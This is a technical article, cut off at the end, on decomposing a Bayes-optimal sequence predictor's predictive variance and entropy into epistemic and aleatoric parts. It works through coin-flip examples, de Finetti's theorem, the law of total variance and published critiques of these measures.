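# Splitting a learned sequence predictor's variance into epistemic and aleatoric parts

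## Sequence predictors and the two kinds of uncertainty

A sequence predictor is a model that takes the items seen so far, called its context, and returns a probability distribution over the next one. A language model does this for words, and a simple counting rule can do it for coin flips. The distribution can be spread out for two reasons. The process that generates the sequence may be partly random, so that the next item would stay uncertain however many items the predictor had seen. The context may also be too short to identify the process.

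One coin has come up heads in half of its million flips. Another has never been flipped and came out of a bag of bent coins in which every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally common. The right forecast for both is a 50% chance of heads. A hundred flips would barely change the forecast for the first coin but would almost surely change the forecast for the second, perhaps to 20% or 90%.

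Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not yet knowing what the process is. The predicted probability is 50% for both coins, so it doesn't show how much of each kind is present. The fair coin has only aleatoric uncertainty. The unflipped bent coin has both kinds, because it would still land partly by chance if its bias were known. Its aleatoric part is smaller on average than the fair coin's, because a strongly bent coin of known bias is easier to predict.

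The difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty doesn't matter for a single bet. National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel's review of guidance for earthquake-hazard studies, illustrates this with a coin flip. The uncertainty is aleatoric before the flip and epistemic once the coin has landed but nobody has looked, and a rational person would make the same bet in both cases.

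The distinction does matter when deciding whether to gather data. Suppose a player wins by calling the next flip correctly and may pay for test flips first. Test flips of the fair coin are worth nothing, since the chance of winning stays at 50%. A single test flip of the unflipped coin raises the chance to two thirds, if the player calls whichever side came up. Even unlimited testing raises it only to 75% on average, because the remaining uncertainty is all aleatoric.

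*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical case in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best setting of a system with a limited number of trials and uses a predictor's uncertainty to choose each one. If it uses the total uncertainty, it runs too many trials in regions that are merely noisy. Existing methods built on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, use the total.

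### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive distribution

The Bayesian treatment starts from a latent parameter, an unknown quantity θ that fixes the probabilities generating the sequence. For a coin, θ is the bias, the probability of heads. The prior p(θ) is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ before any flips. For the coin from the bag it is uniform between 0 and 1. When a context D arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, which gives more weight to the values of θ that made D likely:

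p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

Say the coin from the bag has now shown 7 heads in 10 flips. The probability of such a record, in the order in which it happened, is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Multiplying this by the flat prior and rescaling gives a Beta(8, 4) distribution, a hump with its peak at 0.7 and its mean at 2/3. To forecast the next item x, the Bayesian averages the forecasts of all possible coins, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

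p(x | D) = ∫ p(x | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

With a uniform prior, the chance of heads is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), here 8/12 or two thirds. This is slightly below the observed 70% because the prior pulls the estimate towards one half. A predictor is Bayes-optimal if its output equals the posterior predictive distribution for the process that actually generates its sequences.

The same flips give different forecasts under different priors. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) considers a source with two possible coins, with biases 0.8 and 0.2, equally likely at the start. One head moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.68. The forecast depends only on s, the number of heads minus the number of tails, because the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 4ˢ / (1 + 4ˢ). For 7 heads and 3 tails, s is 4, so the posterior probability is 256/257 and the forecast is almost exactly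 0.80, compared with two thirds for the coin from the bag.

The forecast is also a poor guide to how much a predictor still has to learn. Under the uniform prior, the predicted probability of heads is 2/3 after one head in one flip and also after 7 heads in 10. One more head raises the first forecast to 3/4 but the second only to 9/13, about 0.69, because the posterior is much narrower after ten flips than after one.

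### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

All of this assumes that a latent parameter exists. A sequence predictor need not contain one, since it only maps contexts to forecasts. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti connects sequence predictors to latent parameters when the order of the sequence carries no information, a property called exchangeability. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) defines a sequence as exchangeable if, for every length n, any reordering of its first n items has the same probability as the original.

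The counting rule for the coin from the bag passes this test. It gives both heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3. But the flips are not independent, because each head raises the predicted probability of heads on the next flip. Two heads in a row have probability 1/2 × 2/3, or one third, while two flips of a fair coin would give one quarter.

De Finetti's theorem covers every infinite exchangeable sequence. For coin flips it guarantees a distribution π over θ such that any particular run of n flips with k heads has probability

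∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ π(dθ)

This is the probability the run would have if someone had drawn a bias from π and then flipped that one coin n times. Even if nobody did, a person or network whose forecasts treat order as irrelevant behaves as if there were a latent parameter θ with prior π. This parameter is the long-run fraction of heads and, as Fortini and colleagues note, the value to which the forecasts converge. Epistemic uncertainty about θ is therefore uncertainty about something we would learn by observing the rest of the sequence.

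The sequence must be infinite, because a finite exchangeable sequence may not be a mixture of coins. If an urn holds one red and one black ball and we draw both, red-black and black-red each have probability one half, so the two draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of coins gives these probabilities, because every such mixture gives a positive probability to drawing the same colour twice.

Ordinary text is not exchangeable either, because shuffling the words of a sentence changes its probability. A related theorem by Diaconis and Freedman likewise provides a latent parameter for some sequences in which order matters. Aswadi and colleagues apply it to sequences whose probability depends only on their first item and on how often each item follows each other item. If every item also keeps recurring, the latent parameter is a table of transition probabilities.

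### Why log loss yields the posterior predictive distribution

Computing a posterior is easy for a coin but usually intractable for more complex models. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how ordinary training leads a network to the same forecasts without computing the posterior. The training procedure draws a θ from the prior and generates a sequence from it. The network, which never receives θ, forecasts each item from the ones before it. The penalty for each item is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the item that came. The procedure then adjusts the network's weights to lower the penalty, clears the network's memory and starts again with a new θ. A network trained this way is called a meta-trained predictor.

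The argument takes a few lines. Let q(s) be the probability that the network's successive forecasts, multiplied together, give to a whole sequence s. Adding up the log losses along the sequence gives −log q(s). This penalty depends on s but not on the θ behind it, so in the long-run average only the overall frequency of each sequence counts, with all the coins mixed together:

p(s) = ∫ p(s | θ) p(θ) dθ

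The average penalty is then the sum over all sequences of p(s) × (−log q(s)), and this sum splits into two terms:

average log loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the mixture and does not depend on the network's weights. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best possible network has q = p, and its forecast for the next item x after a context D must be p(D, x) / p(D). Writing out both mixtures and applying Bayes' rule shows that this ratio is the posterior predictive distribution, the average of p(x | θ, D) over the posterior p(θ | D). The proof does not assume exchangeability.

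In the coin example, if we draw 1.1 million coins from the bag and flip each ten times, about 100,000 of the sequences will contain exactly 7 heads. Most of those come from coins with a bias around 0.7, because such coins produce 7 heads most often. About two thirds of the 100,000 continue with another head. Sampling the data this way already applies Bayes' rule, so the network only has to match the frequency with which heads follow, which log loss rewards. Ortega and colleagues call such data Bayes-filtered.

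The conclusion holds only if the network has enough capacity to represent the optimal forecasts and its memory distinguishes all the contexts that call for different forecasts. For coins, this means remembering the counts of heads and tails. Training must also converge fully, on enough sequences for the average loss over the sample to approximate the true average. Near the optimum, log loss penalizes errors only weakly. A network that answered 0.7 instead of two thirds after 7 heads in 10 tosses would add only about 0.004 bits to its expected loss on that forecast. Errors on contexts that almost never occur in training add almost nothing to the average loss, so Ortega and colleagues expect a close match only for the more probable sequences.

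Finally, the test sequences must come from the training distribution. A network trained only on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 should predict about an 80% chance of heads after 7 heads in 10 flips, whichever coin produced them. If the coin came from the bag, that prediction is wrong, though it is optimal for the training coins. The proof also gives no guarantee for sequences longer than any in training, where the result depends on how the network generalises.

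### How close trained networks come

The early tests used LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a memory from one item to the next. Ortega and colleagues trained one with just 20 cells on ten-flip sequences and plotted its memory states, which formed a lattice much like that of a machine that counts heads and tails. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, then made the comparison systematically on ten prediction tasks with known exact solutions, including coin flips, draws from several categories and Gaussian measurements. For each task, they trained ten networks on sequences of 20 items. They measured the divergence between the networks' forecasts and the exact ones over 500 test sequences and found the two "virtually indistinguishable".

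The networks' internal states matched less closely. A Bayesian counter is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a trained network can end up in two different states. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that such networks may not have fully learned that order is irrelevant. They also point out that their tasks had tractable solutions, and that in harder settings the network may be unable to represent the optimal solution, or training may not find it.

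By 2025 the evidence covered more complex sources and transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews results in which networks came close to Bayes-optimal forecasts for sources that change abruptly partway through a sequence, Markov processes with memories of varying length, and the outputs of short random computer programs. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious about large language models, which train on an unknown mixture of sources. The theory implies that these models approach the Bayesian solution as they improve, but limited capacity, limited data, imperfect optimisation or unfamiliar inputs may keep them away from it.

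The most exact measurements are recent. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tested both on the same sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 forecasts, the transformer trained on only two biases saved 2.293 bits relative to the other, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the corresponding exact Bayesian predictors. So each transformer had learned the prior it was trained on, not just a general counting rule. *Universal priors* (2026) reported a similar result for a different kind of problem, estimating many unknown quantities at once, where a trained transformer came very close to the exact Bayes estimator.

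In one of Feder and Urbanke's harder sources, each symbol stands for a pair of hidden components, and the code that links symbols to pairs changes with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor loses 0.038 bits per forecast relative to a predictor that has the true parameters. Two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost only 0.040, nearly matching the Bayesian predictor, though the experiment does not separate the effects of capacity and training. Another test showed that the transformer also behaved like the Bayesian predictor outside its training distribution, where both predicted badly. Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols of a source so that it no longer belonged to the training family. Even after 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian predictor, still using the training prior, lost 2.299 bits per forecast, and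 the transformer lost 2.309.

These results concern forecasts, not posteriors. Feder and Urbanke caution that matching the Bayesian loss does not prove that a network computes a posterior, and Aswadi and colleagues add that posteriors of different shapes can lead to identical forecasts. The forecast for a coin's next flip depends only on the posterior mean. A network that matches the Bayesian answer perfectly will therefore output two thirds both after one head in one flip and after 7 heads in 10, and we can't tell from that output how much of the uncertainty is epistemic in either case.

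### History of the terms

The distinction is nearly as old as probability theory. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find the aleatoric idea in Pascal and Fermat's work on how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, and the epistemic idea in Pascal's wager on the existence of God, where the answer is fixed but unknown. "Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, which TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification* translates as the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" comes from the Greek *episteme*, meaning knowledge.

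Actuaries make the same split under other names. Credibility theory sets a policyholder's premium from a short record of claims. It separates the "expected value of the process variance", which is the year-to-year variation of a policyholder whose risk is known, from the "variance of the hypothetical means", which is the variation in expected claims between policyholders. The ratio of the first to the second determines how much weight the individual record gets relative to the group average. For coins from the bag, the process variance averages 1/6 and the variance of the means is 1/12, so the ratio is 2 and a record of n flips gets weight n / (n + 2). After 7 heads in 10 flips, the actuary's estimate is (10/12)(0.7) + (2/12)(0.5) = 2/3, the same as the Bayesian forecast.

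The words "aleatory" and "epistemic" became standard in engineering studies of earthquake risk and structural failure. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, called uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. What counts as irreducible under that definition is open to dispute. They also warned that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another, as it does with flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. If every beam in a building shares the same unknown strength of steel, the beams tend to fail together. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, call the 2009 paper seminal and complain that engineers still mix up the two kinds in their calculations.

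The terms spread in deep learning after Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal's 2017 paper *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, which modelled both kinds of uncertainty in networks that interpret images. Current usage in machine learning still follows the engineers' distinction. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, define aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that more data cannot reduce within the chosen class of models, and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about the model, its parameters or the range of cases in which it is valid. They quantify both with the law of total variance, which also underlies the actuaries' two terms.

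## Deriving the decomposition for a Bayes-optimal predictor

Given the posterior over the latent parameter θ, the law of total variance splits a forecast's variance exactly into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part.

### Proof of the law of total variance

Let Y be the next item, coded as a number (for a coin, 1 for heads and 0 for tails). Given θ, let Y have mean m(θ) and variance v(θ). The context D stays fixed throughout, so θ follows the posterior p(θ | D). Write μ for the forecast mean E[Y | D], which is the posterior average of m(θ). The gap between the next item and the forecast mean has two pieces:

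Y − μ = (Y − m(θ)) + (m(θ) − μ)

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, 2(Y − m(θ))(m(θ) − μ). Now average over Y with θ held fixed. The factor m(θ) − μ is then a constant, and Y − m(θ) averages to zero by the definition of m(θ), so the cross term vanishes for every θ. The first square averages to v(θ). Averaging the rest over the posterior gives E[v(θ) | D] + Var(m(θ) | D), or written out in full:

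Var(Y | D) = E[Var(Y | θ) | D] + Var(E[Y | θ] | D)

The left side is the total predictive variance. The first term on the right is the aleatoric variance, which is the variance of a coin's flips given its bias, averaged over the posterior. The second term is the epistemic variance, which measures how much the mean varies across the possible coins. It is also the expected squared distance between the forecast mean and the mean the predictor would give if θ were known.

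The law of total variance holds for any joint distribution of θ and Y in which Y has finite variance. The derivation assumes a Bayes-optimal predictor only so that Var(Y | D) equals the variance of the distribution the predictor outputs.

The formula also assumes that Y and the context D are conditionally independent given θ. Without this assumption, the inner terms are Var(Y | θ, D) and E[Y | θ, D]. For a coin we can drop D from them, because once we know the bias, earlier flips give no more information about the next one. Self and Cheeseman (2013), in *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence*, keep the old data in the inner terms of the two-term formula and drop it only for exchangeable processes. In a Markov chain, the next item depends on the previous one even when the transition table is known, so the inner terms must keep the context. The proof is otherwise the same. When a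 model has several latent variables, the split also depends on which of them are treated as θ, as *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) shows.

Many predictors also receive a test input. Their context is a list of pairs, such as patients' measurements and diagnoses, and they must forecast Y for a new input x:

Var(Y | x, D) = E[Var(Y | x, θ) | D] + Var(E[Y | x, θ] | D)

Here Y must be independent of D given both x and θ, and x alone must carry no information about θ. Fortini and colleagues use this form for TabPFN, with the limiting predictive distribution in place of θ. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses it for language models that receive the pairs as examples in a prompt. Both terms can now vary with the input. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (Haq, 2026) holds the noise variance constant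 in its main experiments, so any change in predictive variance between inputs must come from the epistemic term. The same proof works when Y is a vector, with covariance matrices in place of the variances.

### The coin in full

After 7 heads in 10 flips, the posterior for the coin from the bag is Beta(8, 4). A coin of bias θ has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ). For a Beta(a, b) posterior, the three quantities are:

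- total = ab / (a + b)² = 32/144 = 0.2222
- aleatoric = E[θ(1 − θ) | D] = ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1)) = 32/156 = 0.2051
- epistemic = Var(θ | D) = ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1)) = 32/1872 = 0.0171

The epistemic share of the total is 1 / (a + b + 1), here one thirteenth. The same formulas separate the two contexts that lead to identical forecasts:

| Context | Chance of heads | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
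|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 1/2 | 0.2500 | 0.1667 | 0.0833 |
| 1 head in 1 flip | 2/3 | 0.2222 | 0.1667 | 0.0556 |
| 7 heads in 10 flips | 2/3 | 0.2222 | 0.2051 | 0.0171 |

The total is the same in the last two rows because the variance of a 0-or-1 outcome depends only on its probability. The epistemic part is more than three times as large after one flip as after ten.

The prior affects the split as well as the forecast. If the coin can only have bias 0.2 or 0.8, its flips have variance 0.16 either way, so the aleatoric part is 0.16 whatever the context. After 7 heads in 10 flips, almost all of the posterior probability is on 0.8, so the epistemic variance is only 0.0014.

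### A Gaussian mean with known noise

Suppose a scale gives readings that scatter around an object's true weight θ with known variance σ², and the prior for θ is Gaussian with variance τ². The prior contributes −θ²/(2τ²) to the logarithm of the posterior, and each reading contributes −θ²/(2σ²), plus terms of lower order in θ. The sum is again quadratic, so the posterior is Gaussian, and the reciprocal of its variance is 1/τ² + n/σ² after n readings. Every possible θ has the same noise variance σ², and its mean is θ itself, so

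total = σ² + 1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. With σ² = 4 and τ² = 4 (in squared grams), the total is 4 + 4 = 8 before any readings and 4 + 1 = 5 after three. Unlike in the coin example, the aleatoric term is known from the start and the epistemic term depends on the number of readings but not on their values, so an experimenter could work out the whole split before weighing anything.

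When the outcome depends on a test input x, with Y = θx + noise, the aleatoric variance is still σ², but the epistemic variance is x² Var(θ | D). Uncertainty about the slope θ therefore adds nothing to the predictive variance at x = 0, and adds more as |x| grows.

### Epistemic variance as a covariance

Both terms so far refer to θ, which a trained sequence predictor never outputs. The epistemic term can also be written using only observable items. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the next two items of an infinite exchangeable sequence. By de Finetti's theorem they are independent given θ and have the same mean m(θ). The average of their product, given θ, is therefore m(θ)², and

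Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | D) = E[m(θ)² | D] − (E[m(θ) | D])² = Var(m(θ) | D)

The right side is the epistemic variance. The noise in one flip is independent of the noise in the next, so two future flips can be correlated only through their shared bias.

For the coin, the chance of two more heads is 8/12 × 9/13 = 0.4615. If the flips were independent it would be (2/3)² = 0.4444. The difference is 0.0171, as before. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, write the same quantity as a forecast multiplied by the amount it rises when the predictor sees one such outcome:

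p(heads) × (p(heads | one more head) − p(heads)) = 2/3 × (9/13 − 2/3) = 0.0171

For a coin known to be fair, seeing another head does not change the prediction, so the product is zero. Their version uses the same algebra as the Bayesian one, but averages over inputs that a model fails to distinguish rather than over a posterior.

This identity gives the epistemic variance from forecasts alone, but the forecasts must be accurate because the result depends on a small difference. If a network's second forecast differed from the correct value, 9/13, by 0.01, the estimated epistemic variance would be off by 0.0067, or 39%.

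Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. The two draws from the urn with one red and one black ball have a covariance of −1/4. The identity does not apply to them because they can't be the start of an infinite exchangeable sequence. Trained networks can also produce negative covariances. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) takes the absolute value of the covariance that a network predicts. This gives a usable indicator but hides negative values, which are evidence that the forecasts are inconsistent with any latent parameter.

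The identity needs less than full exchangeability. *Bayes linear adjustment for variance matrices* uses a 1986 theorem by Goldstein for infinite sequences in which only the means, variances and covariances need to be unaffected by order. Under this theorem, each item is the sum of a part M common to all items and a residual uncorrelated with M and with the other residuals. The covariance of any two items is therefore the variance of M.

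Shared uncertainty matters most when a forecast covers many items at once. Adding up the variances and covariances of the next k items gives

Var(Y₁ + … + Yₖ | D) = k × aleatoric + k² × epistemic

For the next 100 flips of the coin, the variance in the number of heads is 20.5 (aleatoric) + 170.9 (epistemic), so the standard deviation is about 14. Treating the bias as exactly two thirds would give a standard deviation of less than 5. Self and Cheeseman give a similar example, in which a manufacturer promises at most 10 defective pins in each box of 100. If the defect rate is known to be 6%, 3.8% of boxes will have more than 10 defective pins. If the 6% is estimated from a sample of only 100 pins, the predicted share rises to 9.9%. With that estimate, the epistemic part is about 1% of the variance for a single pin but half of the variance for a box.

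### Entropy and other losses

Variance needs outcomes that are numbers. For words or diagnoses, the usual choice is entropy, which measures the average surprise of an outcome. It splits in the same way:

H(Y | D) = E[H(Y | θ) | D] + I(Y; θ | D)

The first term on the right is the expected entropy that would remain if we knew θ. The second is the mutual information between the next item Y and θ. Jayasekera and colleagues interpret it both as the amount we expect to learn about θ from observing Y and as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each θ's forecast from the combined forecast, which measures how much the candidates disagree. For the coin after 7 heads in 10 flips, the total of 0.918 bits splits into 0.861 aleatoric and 0.057 epistemic.

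Both splits are cases of a more general one. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, start from any loss function that scores a prediction against an outcome. The Bayes risk is the lowest expected loss that a predictor can reach from the data. They split it as follows:

Bayes risk = lowest expected loss with θ known + minimum excess risk

The minimum excess risk is the extra expected loss a Bayes-optimal predictor incurs because it isn't given θ. It is never negative, because a predictor given θ could ignore it. Squared loss gives the variance split, since the best prediction is the mean and the expected squared error around the mean is the variance. Log loss gives the entropy split. Zero-one loss, which counts wrong predictions, corresponds to the earlier bet on the next flip.

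| Loss | Context | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | No flips | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Squared | 7 heads in 10 | 0.222 | 0.205 | 0.017 |
| Log (bits) | No flips | 1.000 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Log (bits) | 7 heads in 10 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.057 |
| Wrong calls | No flips | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Wrong calls | 7 heads in 10 | 0.333 | 0.317 | 0.016 |

The epistemic share depends on the loss. When the loss counts wrong calls, the share is the largest of any loss before any flips, at one half, but the smallest after ten flips, at about 5%. This is because learning the exact bias after ten flips would change the call only if the coin favoured tails, which has a posterior probability of 11%.

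The figures in the table are for one particular context, whereas Xu and Raginsky average over all the data sets the model could generate. They prove that the averaged excess risk never rises as data accumulate, but the excess risk can rise within a single sequence. For example, the epistemic variance is 0.0099 after seven heads in a row, and a tail on the next flip raises it to 0.0145.

Xu and Raginsky also connect the two most common measures. If outcomes always lie between −b and b, the epistemic variance is at most 2b² times the mutual information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Coding heads and tails as ½ and −½ leaves the variances unchanged and makes the bound half the mutual information. For the coin, the bound is 0.0198 and the epistemic variance is 0.0171.

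### What variance and entropy each miss

Variance captures the size of errors. Suppose one investment pays either 0 or 1 and another pays either 0 or 1,000, with both outcomes equally likely in each case. Both have an entropy of one bit, but their variances differ by a factor of a million. The same applies to the epistemic part. In the weighing-scale example, the mutual information between θ and the next reading is ½ log(1 + epistemic/σ²), so it depends only on the ratio of epistemic variance to noise variance. An error of a gram and an error of a tonne give the same mutual information if the noise grows in proportion.

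Differential entropy, the version of entropy used for continuous outcomes, also changes with the unit of measurement and can be negative. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) counts both properties against it as a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information does not depend on the unit and is never negative.

Epistemic variance, by contrast, depends on θ only through the mean. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be one that always outputs 0 or one that outputs −1 or 1 with equal probability. The mean is 0 in either case, so the epistemic variance is zero. Yet a single output reveals which machine it is, so the mutual information is one bit. Zero is the right answer for someone who only has to guess the next number under squared loss, because knowing the machine would not improve the guess, but not for someone who wants to know how the machine works.

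Distributions with different shapes can also have the same variance. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) compares outputs spread evenly around a circle with outputs concentrated near two opposite points. Both distributions have mean zero and variance 1, but the evenly spread one has higher entropy. When the same comparison is made on higher-dimensional spheres, with the regions around the two points kept at a fixed radius, the entropy gap grows without limit as the dimension increases, while the variances stay equal.

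To apply variance to class labels, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) treats each label as its own yes-or-no outcome with probability θₖ. The aleatoric part for that label is E[θₖ(1 − θₖ)] and the epistemic part is Var(θₖ). Summing each part over the labels gives the totals. The per-label values are useful when some mistakes are worse than others, as when only one of several possible diagnoses leads to an expensive treatment.

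The choice between variance and mutual information may matter little in practice. Sale and colleagues trained five-network ensembles on pictures of clothing and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could pick out handwritten digits as unfamiliar. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, variance scored 0.882 and mutual information 0.895. For networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested on house numbers, the scores were 0.761 and 0.760.

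### Objections to the entropy measures

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics of the entropy split but deny that its terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They list properties that a good measure should have and check whether the terms have them.

One objection is that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance. Critics expect the epistemic part to be largest under a uniform prior over the coin's bias, when a predictor supposedly knows nothing about the coin. But mutual information is then only 0.28 bits, against 0.72 bits of expected entropy. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, although a predictor with that posterior has already ruled out every other bias.

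Switching to variance doesn't remove this objection. The epistemic variance is 1/12 under the uniform prior and 1/4 for the coin with two identical sides. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic variance isn't largest for the uniform distribution either. This ordering makes sense if the aim is to measure how much knowing θ would improve the next forecast. Knowing θ would remove all the uncertainty for the coin with two identical sides, whereas most coins from the bag would remain hard to predict. Measuring ignorance about θ itself requires a different quantity, such as the entropy of the posterior.

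A second objection does separate the two measures. Wimmer and colleagues argue that sliding a posterior along without changing its shape should leave the epistemic part unchanged. Compare a posterior spread evenly over biases from 0.3 to 0.7 with one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. The epistemic variance is 0.0133 for both, while the mutual information is 0.039 bits for the first and 0.043 for the second. (The paper gives 0.04 and 0.08, but the second figure is too high.)

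This is because log loss penalises a given error in probability more heavily near 0 or 1. For small disagreements, mutual information in nats is close to ½ Σ Var(θₖ)/μₖ, where μₖ is the mean probability of label k. For the coin, this approximation gives 0.0385 nats, and the exact mutual information is 0.0397. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses the sum as an epistemic measure and proves that it also changes when the posterior shifts. Whether this sensitivity to location is a flaw depends on the use. Mistaking a risk of 0.1% for 2% can matter far more than mistaking 50% for 52%, but the two errors contribute almost equally to variance.

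Wimmer and colleagues wrongly state that mutual information can fall when a posterior spreads out around an unchanged mean. Such a spread doesn't change the total entropy, which depends only on the mean forecast, and it can't raise the expected entropy, because entropy is concave. Mutual information is the total entropy minus the expected entropy, so it can't fall. The paper's example doesn't support the claim, because it compares two posteriors with different means, 0.7 and 0.5. Sale and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later proved that the label-by-label version of the measure rises under such spreads.

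Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the parts should add up to the total. They argue that if total and epistemic uncertainty both start at their maximum and share the same scale, the aleatoric part must be zero, even for a coin whose flips are random. The argument is valid, but it assumes that all uncertainty is epistemic at the start. In the loss-based account, the parts add up by construction because the epistemic part is defined as the amount by which knowing θ would reduce the loss.

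Two later papers turn this into a general reply. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that a decision-maker's choice of loss determines the right measure of uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) likewise derives the entropy and variance measures from different losses and holds that axioms are unnecessary. These arguments settle which measure to use for a given decision, but not which to use when the user has no particular decision in mind.

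### The aleatoric term is itself an estimate

Wimmer and colleagues' most practical objection applies equally to variance. The coin has a single bias, θ*, so the true noise in its flips is θ*(1 − θ*). The aleatoric term instead averages θ(1 − θ) over the posterior, so it can differ from the true noise. For Beta(8, 4), the average is 0.205 and the posterior standard deviation of θ(1 − θ) is 0.043. The true noise would be 0.25 if the coin were fair and 0.09 if its bias were 0.9.

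Jayasekera and colleagues therefore call the aleatoric term a Bayesian estimator, which approaches the true value if the posterior concentrates on the true θ. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that it can be far off when there is little data. The error can go in either direction. Under the uniform prior, ten flips of a fair coin give an aleatoric variance of 0.215 on average, below the true 0.25. Ten flips of a two-headed coin give 0.071, although the true value is 0. The word "irreducible" therefore applies only to the true noise, since the estimate can rise or fall as flips come in.

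For a Bayes-optimal predictor these movements cancel out. Averaged over all the coins in the bag and all the sequences they produce, the aleatoric variance stays at its starting value of 1/6 after any number of flips. The expected entropy also stays constant on average. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on increasing amounts of data, using ensembles of ten networks and a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. They expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards the true noise, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. An exact Bayesian predictor's estimate would show no trend on average over its prior, so a consistent fall suggests that the approximate posteriors, or the priors behind them, fit the data poorly.

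We also can't tell from an exact split whether the forecast is right. Alamri and colleagues add a third term, bias, which measures the distance between the average forecast and the true distribution. Under squared loss, if the coin that showed 7 heads in 10 flips is actually fair, the bias is (2/3 − 1/2)² = 0.028. The predictor can calculate the two uncertainty terms from its posterior, but it can't calculate the bias without knowing the true θ.

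## How the epistemic part shrinks as data accumulate

More data make a Bayes-optimal predictor more accurate on average, entirely by reducing the epistemic variance. The proof applies the law of total variance a second time, to the mean m(θ) instead of the next item.

### The expected fall from one observation

Write V for the epistemic variance Var(m(θ) | D) and μ for the forecast mean. When the next item Y arrives, the posterior changes. The forecast mean becomes μ′ and the epistemic variance becomes V′, and both depend on what Y turns out to be. Splitting the variance of m(θ) according to the value of Y gives

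V = E[V′ | D] + Var(μ′ | D)

The forecast mean is a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its present value. (A predictor that could expect its forecast to rise should have raised it already.) So μ′ varies around μ, and the last term is the expected squared change in the forecast:

V − E[V′ | D] = E[(μ′ − μ)² | D]

Squares are never negative, so the epistemic variance never rises on average, and it falls whenever the next item might move the forecast. For the coin that has shown 7 heads in 10 flips, the eleventh flip has these effects:

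| | Probability | Forecast | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | | 0.6667 | 0.0171 | 0.2051 | 0.2222 |
| After a head | 2/3 | 0.6923 | 0.0152 | 0.1978 | 0.2130 |
| After a tail | 1/3 | 0.6154 | 0.0169 | 0.2198 | 0.2367 |
| Average after the flip | | 0.6667 | 0.0158 | 0.2051 | 0.2209 |

The epistemic variance falls by 0.0013 on average, and the average squared change in the forecast is 2/3 × (1/39)² + 1/3 × (2/39)², which is also 0.0013.

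The aleatoric variance stays constant on average because it is the posterior average of v(θ), and the posterior average of any fixed function of θ is a martingale. The total therefore falls on average by exactly as much as the epistemic part. After a tail, however, the aleatoric estimate rises by 0.0147, far more than the epistemic variance falls, so the total rises.

### Epistemic variance as a sum of future changes

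The same equation holds for the flip after next, and for every later one. Adding them up from the present context of n items to some later length N gives

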